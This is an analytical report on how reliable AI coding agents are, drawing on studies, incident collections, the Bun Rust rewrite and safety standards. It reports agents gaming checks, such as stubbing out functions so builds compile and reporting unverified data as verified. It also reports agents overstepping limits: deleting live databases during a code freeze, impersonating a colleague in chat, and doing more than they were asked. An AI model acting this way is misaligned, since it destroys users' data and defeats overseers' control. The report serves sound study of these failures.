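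When checks are expensive, the harness can check after every k steps and go back to the last good checkpoint if something is wrong. A segment of k steps is right with probability (1 − e)^k, so it takes 1/(1 − e)^k attempts on average, and each attempt costs k + c. The total is

(n/k) × (k + c)/(1 − e)^k.

More frequent checkpoints cost more in checking but reduce the work that has to be repeated after an error. When errors are rare, the cheapest interval is roughly √(c/e) steps, where c is the cost of a check, measured in calls, and e is the error rate per step. With a 1% error rate and a check that costs as much as four calls, this approximation gives 20 steps, and the exact formula gives 18.

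Zhao and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations on 16-digit numbers. The model got about 4.9% of steps wrong. If errors compound, about 45% of unchecked chains should succeed at that rate, and 51 out of 100 did. With checks every four steps, one chain out of 100 failed. Checking raised the number of calls per chain from 16 to the equivalent of about 25, as the team had predicted.

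The simple compounding argument and the remedy therefore both work quite well for a frontier model on a chain like this. But the task made checking unusually easy. An ordinary program could combine four calculations into a single formula, so checking the whole segment took only one calculation. There is no such shortcut for checking four edits to the shop's tax code. The team also found that the error rate varied sharply from one point in a chain to another, which weakens voting for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave.

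In another test, the model worked on chains of 16 mathematics problems in which each answer fed into the next. It got all 70 chains right when it worked through the problems one at a time with a check on each. When it solved a whole chain in one call, it got 65 final answers right, one of them despite a wrong intermediate answer. The same happened in two chains in a third condition, so an intermediate error doesn't always make the final answer wrong.

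### Losing track of the state

Voting can make each calculation reliable without ensuring that the model keeps track of the whole task. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (September 2026), Pai and Xian had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, compute an MD5 hash. MD5 updates four numbers over 64 rounds, which took 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them in the right order and carry the four numbers from one call to the next. At 99% accuracy per call, only 14% of runs would succeed.

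At the provider where the driver worked best, 34 runs produced a hash and 21 of those hashes (62%) were right, which corresponds to about 99.8% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs produced no hash because the driver got stuck in a loop, the driver stopped early, or the researchers aborted the run during development. If all 71 count as failures, the success rate is 20%.

Pai and Xian then replaced the exact tools with a second copy of the model, the worker, which did each calculation three times and took a majority vote. The worker usually erred by subtracting the wrong multiple of 2^32 when a sum was too large, and voting removed nearly all such errors. The driver caused nearly every failed run. If it had already passed on a wrong number, correcting every calculation by hand would not have prevented the failure.

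The driver most often made mistakes when reordering the four numbers at the end of a round. A stranger mistake appeared in seven long runs, which all jumped from round 39 to round 48. None of the successful runs did this. Because the jump came at the same place every time, a vote among several drivers might not remove it.

The driver also depended on seeing its own earlier reasoning. When the harness left that out, runs usually failed within 12 to 24 calls. Pai and Xian conclude that a model can manage a long exact procedure if it gets the right context. That is sometimes true, but for work that has to be right, their results better support keeping the state in ordinary software. MAKER's harness did this by writing the current position into every prompt, and a few variables would have held MD5's four numbers without error.

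### Where long runs go wrong

The state in a real project includes not only numbers but also beliefs, such as what the customer wants and which file causes the bug. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) traced how 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems went wrong. Most of the tasks were questions that required research, and some were programming tasks.

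The fault that caused a failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. Of these faults, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were invented facts or results. Wang and colleagues also cite a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error usually came early and its symptoms appeared much later. Early faults fit a falling hazard rate, but an agent may also waste many steps after going wrong, which would make the fault look earlier as a share of the run.

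In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on that evidence. In one case, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the affected gyms as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed it. Usually the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

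These figures can't show how often agents recover, because the study included only failed runs. A run in which an agent noticed and fixed its mistake would probably have succeeded, and so been left out. Claude annotated the runs, and the team has not yet measured how closely people would agree with its annotations. In the 88 runs with human labels, Claude placed the start of the failure within one step of the human label 59% of the time.

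The team also judged which safeguards could have addressed each fault, but did not rerun the agents with those safeguards. More than one safeguard could apply to the same run.

| Safeguard | Share of runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| A definition of the task and its limits, fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the actual files or systems before acting | 43% |
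| A rule for stopping when the run makes no progress | 40% |

Restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the agent would have resumed with the same fault. Zhao and colleagues' checkpoint formula assumes that each new attempt has a fresh chance of being right, which may not be true when the plan is bad.

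Restoring the agent also doesn't undo its effects on other systems. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Going back to a checkpoint would not have restored the account's old name. Almost none of the 95 runs touched a shared system, so the study provides little evidence about agents that act directly on live systems.

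### Dividing real work into checkable steps

Splitting a task into small steps doesn't by itself make success more likely. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a 27-hour horizon has a 97.5% chance of completing each hour's work, so its chance of completing all 27 hours is still 50%. If k is 0.6 and each hour counts as a new task, the chance is 91% for each hour and only 7.5% for all 27. The 7.5% figure would be too pessimistic if the hazard falls only because some tasks are easier than others. Any improvement has to come from checking each piece before the next one builds on it.

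Some software work divides well because each piece can be checked on its own, as Regehr's compiler bugs could. But METR deliberately builds long tasks that can't easily be split into independent pieces, and it doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Its typical example is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. An agent therefore can't list all the steps in advance.

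Even when a task can be written as a list of steps, somebody has to choose the steps, and checking each one doesn't test that choice. For example, a plan for the shop's tax fix that left out refunds could pass a check at every step. If the plan is right 90% of the time, perfect execution can't raise the success rate above 90%.

Models seem to be weaker at this kind of judgment than at checkable work. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. Neither test asked a model to divide up a software project, so the evidence is indirect.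 In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis experiment, which came closer, teams that divided up the program did worse than single agents.

Small checked steps can therefore stop slips from building up, but they don't protect against a bad plan. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that many of the worst errors enter during planning, and a person can review a plan in a few minutes, before the agent has built anything on it. For debugging, the person would have to review the plan again whenever it changes.

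## What has happened with agents' code in production

Once code is in production, developers mostly learn about its mistakes from users and monitoring tools. They then fix the faulty change or revert to the old code. A project's history records both, so researchers have used fixes and reverts to compare agents' changes with people's.

### Comparisons with human-written changes

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of agents, such as a commit (a saved change) that names Claude Code as co-author. It then compared how often developers reverted commits by agents and commits by people.

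| Agent | Agent's commits reverted | Human commits reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

OpenHands did worse than people. Khosravani and Mockus suggest this is because developers often use it in new projects, where they try things out and discard them. But the kind of work could also explain why the other two agents did better. About 55% of Claude Code's commits mentioned fixing a bug, compared with 42% of human commits in the same projects, and developers may have less reason to revert a bug fix than a new feature.

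The two researchers also measured how often people's bug fixes came right after an agent's commit to the same file. If an agent makes 30% of a project's commits, and these cause bugs as often as anyone else's, about 30% of people's bug fixes should follow one of its commits. The actual share was a third of the expected share for Claude Code, 38% of it for OpenHands and 56% of it for Aider.

This result looks very good for agents, but the measure leaves out bugs that agents fixed themselves, and fixing bugs is a large part of what these agents do. People may also tend to fix the files they normally work on, while agents work on other files.

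*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs to the pull requests that introduced them and found no link between agents' work and a higher risk of defects. The share of agents' pull requests that introduced bugs fell over time, but only one quarterly drop was statistically significant, and people have had less time to find the bugs in newer code.

Microsoft's *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026) provides the clearest figures from a single project. The project is the core of .NET, which more than seven million developers use each month. Between May 2025 and March 2026, the team merged 535 of the agent's pull requests and later reverted three (0.6%), compared with 33 of 4,251 other changes (0.8%). With only three reverts, the agent's true rate could be from about 0.1% to 1.6%, which is up to twice the rate for other changes.

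Those 535 changes had already passed strict review. The team rejected about a third of the agent's pull requests on which it reached a decision, compared with 13% of those by Microsoft's own staff. Maintainers also chose the agent's tasks, and mostly kept for themselves the ones that needed more judgment. About two-thirds of the lines the agent added were tests. The revert rates therefore suggest that careful reviewers can keep an agent's bad changes out of a large project, but not that the agent writes code as well as the staff do.

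*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that Duma and colleagues found no record of human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests, though someone may have read the code without leaving a comment. The paper also cites a study by Rahman and Shihab, in which developers modified agents' code less often than human-written code. Changes to agents' code more often corrected a mistake than adapted the code to a new need, which was not true of changes to human-written code.

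*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) accounted better than most studies for differences in who uses AI and for which tasks. It compared pull requests with and without an AI label by the same author in the same month at one company. After an AI-labeled pull request, the author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which bugs should not affect. The study's estimate of the difference between the two effects was well under one point and could easily be chance (p = 0.78). Authors who used AI were doing more work overall, so the increase in bug fixes does not show that the AI code had more bugs. The comparison is coarse, because it counts any bug fix in the repository, whatever code it fixed, and misses fixes by other people.

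*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found that agents made breaking changes, which stop other code from working, less often than people when writing new code but more often when maintaining old code. The paper also cites a count by CodeRabbit, which found 1.7 times as many issues in AI-generated code as in human code across 470 open-source pull requests. CodeRabbit sells automated code review, so it benefits from such a finding. Issues in a pull request also may never reach users, because review is meant to catch them.

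On balance, merged code written by agents does not seem to fail much more often than merged code written by people. Nobody assigned the tasks at random, so these comparisons can't show whether that would hold if agents and people received the same tasks. They also count every fix equally, whether the problem was a misspelled label or a day-long outage.

### The Bun rewrite

The best-documented large project is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Bun was written in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and the team was constantly fixing crashes and memory leaks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how agents translated all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Rust's compiler rejects many memory mistakes. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and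 made the model the agents used.

About 64 copies of Claude worked at a time. For every change, one agent wrote the code and two others reviewed it for faults. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. One reviewer noticed code that had compiled without an error but freed memory that another part of the program still needed.

Agents also took shortcuts. When Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile, Claude began replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and adding long comments to justify its workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. He generally corrected the process that produced the code instead of editing the code by hand.

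The most important check was Bun's existing test suite. The team had written it in TypeScript, so it ran unchanged on the Rust version. On Linux, its approximately 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the rewrite only after the whole suite had passed on six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. The agents had not skipped or deleted any tests.

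By July, users and developers had still found 19 regressions, things that worked before the rewrite and then stopped working. That is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original code. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line of the Zig code added a file to a list while checking that a condition was true. Zig always evaluates such a condition, but Rust leaves the equivalent line out of release builds. The file therefore never reached the list, and some web projects failed to update properly during development. The test version of Bun worked because it kept the line.

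Another regression came from a placeholder that an agent never replaced. It lowered the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

Both mistakes were design faults, so running three copies of Bun would not have helped. The matching lines may have been hard for reviewers to catch because they looked like a perfect translation.

The first stable version in Rust, described in *Bun 1.4* (2026), came out on 20 August. Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) announced fixes for 202 issues and labeled at least eight of them as regressions in 1.4.0. One regression could make a web request with a time limit of four seconds or less time out too early. The notes don't separate regressions caused by the translation from those caused by 1.4.0's many new features, so the 19 regressions known in July are a minimum.

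The rewrite also fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig version, by Sumner's count. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6.7 gigabytes to 0.6. Some of the improvement came from Rust, which frees memory automatically, and some of the old bugs may have been easy to fix. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) argues that Bun's code was poor long before agents wrote any of it. Kelley created Zig, so he has an interest in blaming the programmers rather than the language.

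Outsiders have confirmed parts of this account. Prisma, a company that hosts applications, had found that the Zig version's database connections stopped working after a paused application resumed, so new queries waited forever. An engineer there told Sumner that the Rust version handled the same situation perfectly. Willison (2026) found the new Bun's version number in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic was already using it.

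A translation is close to the best case for agents, because the old program defines what the new one should do. Bun also had an unusually large test suite and an expert who watched the work for most of the 11 days. GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent, at more than 800,000 lines, is another success on this scale. But both companies sell coding agents, and a company whose rewrite fails has little reason to write about it. These two successes show that such projects can work, but we can't estimate from them how often they do.

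### A one-word error that passed review

A much smaller change caused an outage in 2025. Schneier (2025), in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*, describes a model that was refactoring a program, or reorganizing its code without changing what it does. While moving a block of code from one file to another, the model changed "break", which tells the program to leave a loop, to "continue", which tells it to start the next pass. After recording an error, the program now repeated the loop endlessly instead of leaving it, and the system crashed.

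According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, the team had relied on people to check the refactoring by eye. A wrong word is easy to overlook in a long block of code that is supposed to be unchanged. Tests often miss this kind of mistake too, because the faulty line runs only after something else has gone wrong.

This error resembles a flipped bit more closely than most agent errors do, because the moved code had one correct value, the original, and a second attempt would probably have copied it correctly. A program that compared the old block with the new one would have found the difference, much as a checksum does. According to another comment, the tool's developer responded by letting the agent copy and paste, so ordinary software moves the text and the model no longer has to reproduce it.

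Schneier calls the outage a failure of "processing integrity". He thinks engineers can patch this exact failure, but the larger problem is much harder. Most of Bun's regressions support his view, since the lines that caused them were wrong because they matched the original.

### Agents acting on live systems

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a service for building software with AI, reportedly deleted a customer's live database. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records of agent failures and demonstrated weaknesses, notes that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent had repeatedly been told not to make changes.

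The instruction was clear, so better wording would probably not have prevented the deletion. Evidently nothing outside the model enforced the freeze. If the agent's account had been given read-only access to the database, the same command would have failed with an error.

In July 2026, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a developer's live database for the test one and destroyed it, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The agent could act on its mistake because it had unlimited permissions, and some of the data was lost permanently because the backups were incomplete.

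Other reports describe similar losses:

- In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*.
- An agent with access to a production server reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release, destroying months of work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.
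- Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, as reported in TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause. A junction is a folder that is really a link to another folder, so a command that clears it out can delete files somewhere else entirely.

Non-determinism was at most a contributing cause of these accidents. The agent might have chosen a safer command on another run, but a perfectly repeatable agent that confused the same two databases would destroy the live one every time, and a deletion command that mishandles junctions will do so on any computer with similar links. The bigger problem with non-determinism is that people can rely less on past behavior, because an agent that has always asked before deleting anything may not ask next time. Nobody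 can read and stop a command that finishes in nine seconds, so any approval has to come before it runs.

The same permissions can also go a long time without causing harm. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who let their agents run commands without human approval, because approving each one slowed them down. Their computers also held passwords for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from production systems. The developers had just created these tables as temporary ones and meant to rebuild them, so the company lost nothing and recorded no security incident. But the setup would not have stopped the agents from deleting an important table.

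Users often don't know what their agents are able to do. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 public complaints about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI in which an agent's actions, or a change to its controls, surprised the user. In 17 of them, the agent had a limit, but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the software enforced it. A hard limit that the user had understood correctly failed in only three. Yan chose the cases for what they could teach, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere, but they suggest that many users overestimate how much an instruction or a setting protects them.

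Larger collections of incidents show what kinds of damage people report. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists 199 incidents, of which 72 caused harm outside tests and demonstrations. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 cases involving files, including demonstrated attacks. Among the cases where the report included whether the data could be recovered, 23% of users had permanently lost all of it and another 17% had lost part of it. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), 31% of incidents involved data loss, and 75% left a system working worse. In one incident, an agent spent eight hours deleting 3,421 lines of working code and adding 555 lines that didn't work.

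The security company Cyera has published its own list, *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, of 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such damage.

None of these collections can show how often agents cause accidents. People report dramatic losses but seldom report a deleted file that they restored from a backup, which makes permanent loss look more common than it is. But companies have good reasons to keep their worst accidents private. Estimating the accident rate would require knowing how many commands agents ran on systems where a mistake could do serious harm, and nobody seems to publish that number. Dividing by commits instead could make accidents look misleadingly rare, because there are only a few hundred published incidents and Khosravani and Mockus counted more than 320,000 agent commits a month in public code at the peak.

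*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) avoids some of this bias by analyzing 20,574 real working sessions, whether or not anyone complained. In 10.2% of the episodes where an agent departed from what the developer wanted, it did more than it was asked to do. In 39% of those cases, it had also misread the request. For example, some agents treated a question about the code as permission to change it. Mistakes in operating the computer, such as a malformed command or a test run against the wrong target, made up 2.9% of all the episodes. Agents corrected about a fifth of these mistakes themselves, often because an error message appeared immediately.

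The percentages are shares of the episodes that went wrong, not of all sessions, so they don't give an accident rate. They do suggest that the kind of mistake behind the famous deletions is a small part of what goes wrong in everyday use. Developers can usually undo the result.

### What developers report

Surveys cover far more companies than any case study, but their sponsors often sell products related to the findings. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes an October survey by the research firm Coleman Parkes for Undo, which sells AI tools for finding the causes of bugs. The survey found that coding agents had sped up writing code but moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. This may well be right, and it resembles what Thoughtworks heard at its retreat, but Undo would have had less reason to publicize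 the opposite finding.

Companies that sell coding agents have the opposite interest. Khosravani and Mockus cite a 2023 survey by GitHub, which sells Copilot, in which 92% of developers said they used AI coding tools. They warn that respondents tend to give answers that make them look good, and that a survey can't measure how much of the code AI wrote.

Developers can also describe their experience accurately but misjudge its cause. At the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, people who used AI opened more bug fixes afterwards, and could have truthfully said so in a survey. They might not have noticed that their pull requests for new features had also increased by nearly the same amount.

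## How reliable is reliable enough

Even if we knew exactly how often coding agents fail, we would still have to decide what failure rate is acceptable for each use. An online shop might tolerate one bad change in fifty on its product pages, but probably not in the code that takes payments. People have proposed several ways to set the limit, and the results differ by many orders of magnitude.

### As good as a human developer

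A common proposal is that an agent should make no more mistakes than a person would, which is how Trail of Bits judged models. This makes sense if a person would otherwise do the work. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that surgeons make enough mistakes that even a moderately dependable surgical robot would often reduce the risk.

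But the proposal doesn't specify which person. Schleier-Smith cites a count of 17 errors across eleven versions of the Space Shuttle's software, and estimates that typical commercial software has about 1,000 times as many bugs per line. If every version had about 420,000 lines, typical software has nearly four bugs per thousand lines. An agent that left one bug per thousand lines would easily beat that, but would still leave about 270 times as many bugs per line as the Shuttle's programmers. The amount of code also matters, because an agent that makes as many mistakes per line as a person but writes ten times as many lines produces ten times as many bugs.

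People and language models with the same error rate can also make different kinds of mistakes. Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that people's mistakes tend to cluster. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. People also make more mistakes when tired, so casinos rotate their dealers. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models make mistakes at seemingly random points and with complete confidence, so safeguards designed for people may miss them.

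Suppose a programmer and an agent each get 20 of 1,000 changes wrong. If 15 of the programmer's mistakes are in the 100 changes to unfamiliar code, a careful reviewer can find those 15 by studying only those 100. If the agent's mistakes fall evenly across its work, the reviewer has to study 750 changes to find 15.

Agents' errors are probably less random than that. The article dates from January 2025, and later studies found that agents fail some tasks on every run and often share mistakes. But reviewers can use these patterns only if they know them. Almeida and colleagues found that models had trouble with different contest problems than people did, so a reviewer's sense of difficulty may be a poor guide to where agents fail.

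### Weighing the benefit against the loss

A team can also compare what a change is worth with the harm it might do. Let B be the benefit of a change that works, p the probability that it fails, and L the loss if it does, including the benefit the team then misses. The team should release the change if

B > pL.

The table applies this rule to two changes to the shop's software, with invented figures.

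| | Product page | Payment code |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $200 | $200 |
| Loss if the change fails | $500 | $100,000 |
| Expected loss at a 2% failure rate | $10 | $2,000 |
| Highest acceptable failure rate | 40% | 0.2% |

The 40% limit is far too high, because the loss per failure grows with the number of failures. One broken page may cost $500, but a shop whose pages keep breaking will lose customers for good.

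More checking can make the payment change worth releasing. If extra tests cut its failure rate from 2% to 0.1%, the expected loss drops to $100, and the shop comes out ahead if the tests cost less than the remaining $100.

If a programmer would otherwise make the change, the shop should compare the agent with the programmer. Suppose the programmer costs $300 more per change but fails 1% of the time, while the agent fails 2% of the time. The agent's extra failures cost an average of $5 per change on the product page and $1,000 per change in the payment code. The shop should use the agent for the product page and the programmer for the payment code.

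All this depends on estimates of p and L, which are hardest to make for rare disasters. In *It's time to be right*, Brooker (2026) illustrates the range of agents' results with a Cauchy distribution, a curve on which extreme values are so common that it has no average. If losses followed such a curve, there would be no expected loss to calculate. Brooker, who works at Amazon Web Services (AWS), instead sorts agents by how often their work has defects and how serious those defects are. The table shows who could use each kind of agent.

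| | Minor defects | Serious defects |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | People who don't mind sloppy work, for example in a one-off script | Almost nobody |
| Rare | Everybody | Experts who can review, debug and run the software |

Brooker expects defects to limit the use of agents more than gaps in capability will, and wants benchmarks to measure how serious each failure is. An agent that solves a task once in ten attempts isn't much help if the other nine results are wrong in serious ways that are hard to notice. AWS sells tools for preventing such defects, so it would benefit if customers shared Brooker's view.

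The severity of a failure can also determine how a company responds. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter from its guide to running large services, compares two faults in an app that stores contacts. If profile pictures sometimes failed to appear, engineers would work on the problem while the app kept running. If the app showed one user's private contacts to another, Google would consider it appropriate to shut down the whole app.

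### Catching and undoing mistakes

The loss also depends on how long a fault lasts. In *From Correctness to Recoverability*, the blogger fffej asks whether bugs matter as much if developers can fix them ten times faster. Suppose a fault in the payment code costs the shop $500 a minute until somebody reverts the change, and the change would have been worth $200.

| What the shop does | Loss | Highest acceptable failure rate |
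|---|---|---|
| Reverts the change after a day | $720,200 | 0.03% |
| Reverts it after ten minutes | $5,200 | 4% |
| Releases it to 1% of customers first and reverts after ten minutes | $250 | 80% |

Fast recovery can therefore justify a much lower standard of reliability, but only for faults that somebody notices. A small release also reveals rare faults more slowly. If the shop takes 10,000 orders a day and the new code handles 1% of them, a fault that affects one order in a thousand will appear about once every ten days. The blogger's example of an unnoticed fault is Excel's automatic formatting, which corrupted genomics data for years. Agents could introduce many small errors like this without causing an obvious crash.

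Reverting code doesn't repair stored data either. The shop might revert a faulty tax change within ten minutes, but the wrong amounts would still be in its accounts and on customers' cards. The blog post treats this as one of the unsolved problems for software that repairs itself.

When an agent acts directly on a live system, the required reliability should depend on the command. It can be fairly low for restarting a server, because restarting the wrong one usually does limited damage, but it has to be far higher for deleting data.

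### Error budgets

Companies that run online services already decide in advance how much failure to allow, usually by setting an availability target with several nines, such as 99.9%. Google's *Availability Table* converts such targets into permitted downtime, and the figures below follow its method.

| Target | Downtime per month | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours | 3.65 days |
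| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 8.76 hours |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 52.6 minutes |

Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes of downtime, because some part of a worldwide service is almost always running. A service with 2.5 million requests a day and a 99.99% target can fail up to 250 of them and still meet the target.

The permitted amount of failure is the service's error budget. Developers can keep releasing changes while some of it remains. Once it runs out, Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* prescribes a freeze on all changes except urgent security and bug fixes.

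An error budget applies to agents' changes without any new rules. Suppose every bad change takes the shop offline for ten minutes. A target of 99.9% availability then allows about four bad changes a month. If 1% of people's changes are bad, the shop can release about 400 changes a month. If agents enable it to release 4,000 and are as reliable as people, the shop would use up the month's budget in about three days. To stay within the budget, it would have to reduce the share of bad changes to 0.1% or recover in one minute instead of ten.

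Google also avoids exceeding its targets by much, because extra reliability slows feature development. Someone whose phone works 99% of the time can't tell a 99.99% service from a 99.999% one. After buying YouTube in 2006, Google gave it a lower reliability target than its products for businesses, since YouTube was growing fast and new features mattered more.

Error budgets count only the failures that monitoring detects. A checkout page that charges tax twice still loads normally, so monitoring that checks only whether pages load will record every wrong order as a success.

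### Safety standards and AI-written code

The targets are far stricter where failures can kill people. IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For systems in continuous use, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the highest requires fewer than one per 100 million hours.

Littlewood and Strigini cite an even stricter requirement for airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. A system that just met it would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They consider the requirement reasonable because an aircraft has many such systems.

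The requirement for airliners excludes software faults. For software, manufacturers follow DO-178C, a standard that sets five levels based on how much harm a failure could do. Aerospace Testing International gives flight controls as an example of level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, and in-flight entertainment as an example of level E, where it wouldn't affect safety. Higher levels require more thorough development and checking, but DO-178C doesn't assign them failure rates.

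*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) criticizes this approach. It argues that the previous version of the standard accepted an inadequate method because nobody could demonstrate the required rate. It also calls it "astonishing" that experts still disagreed about how reliable software is when its developers follow IEC 61508's recommended practices. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) adds that engineers can sometimes measure a program's reliability, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk.

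Regulators have accepted this uncertainty for decades. Johnson and Butler write in *Design for Validation* that the British regulator certified the Airbus A320 while admitting that it could not fully verify the software.

These standards don't require the author of the code to be reliable or repeatable. They require qualification only for tools whose output goes unverified, so engineers don't have to qualify an agent if they check its code as thoroughly as the standard requires for human-written code. Engineers would have to qualify an agent that wrote the tests or reviewed the code if they accepted its results unchecked.

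Qualifying such an agent would be difficult. In *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), who works at Wind River, a maker of software for aircraft and other machines, argues that AI's probabilistic results fit poorly with a process built around predictable tools, so a person has to stay in the loop until the standard changes. Even conventional checking tools are hard to qualify under DO-330, the document on tool qualification. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of one such tool, lists the requirements, including a written description of what the tool should do, a plan for verifying it, and control over which version developers use. Each release that changes the tool's abilities may need to be qualified again. A hosted language model that changes every few months would be even harder to qualify.

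A more promising approach is to have the agent write the code and other tools check it. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, argue that AI-written code that gets little or no review has no path to certification. In their system, a language model writes Java programs and established engineering tools verify them mathematically. They describe the resulting evidence as a step towards certification, so a manufacturer would still have more to do.

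Neither the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) appears to have issued a rule specifically on AI-written code. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, but they cover AI that helps people during aviation work, such as an assistant in the cockpit. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not responded to public comments on them by September 2026. Unmanned Airspace notes that EASA plans to extend the framework to generative AI later.

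For the United States, *BWB and AI*, by the consultancy JDA Solutions, interprets the FAA's documents to mean that design data produced with AI would have to meet the existing safety requirements. This is informed opinion, not a ruling. So for now, manufacturers should expect regulators to hold AI-written code to the same requirements as any other code.

### What testing can prove

Testing can demonstrate modest reliability quite easily. If a program fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes n random tests in a row is

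(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

A program with failure rate p has a chance of about e^(−pn) of passing n tests in a row. That chance falls to 5% when n = ln(20)/p, or about 3/p, so a tester needs about that many passes without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p. Showing that a program fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 tests, and showing that it fails less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000.

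This amount of testing is practical for much ordinary software. Suppose the shop takes 10,000 orders a day and wants its software to miscalculate the tax on fewer than one order a year. That is an error rate below one in 3.65 million, so the software needs to process about 11 million test orders without an error. At 1,000 tests a second, this would take about three hours. However, the test orders have to resemble real ones, and the shop needs a way to determine the correct tax for each.

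The strictest safety requirements are far beyond what testing can practically demonstrate. The table shows how long one copy of a system would have to run without a failure to demonstrate each failure rate with 95% confidence.

| Requirement | Fewer than one failure per | Failure-free running time |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, level 1 | 100,000 hours | 34 years |
| IEC 61508, level 2 | 1 million hours | 342 years |
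| IEC 61508, level 3 | 10 million hours | 3,420 years |
| IEC 61508, level 4 | 100 million hours | 34,200 years |
| Airliners | 1 billion hours | 342,000 years |

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at level 4, but acknowledges that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

Running many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but the wait is still too long for testing to be practical. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider an even stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

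Testing faster than real time is possible only for systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. But a flight-control program receives at least ten inputs a second, so at the same testing speed it would still need at least the full 1.14 million years.

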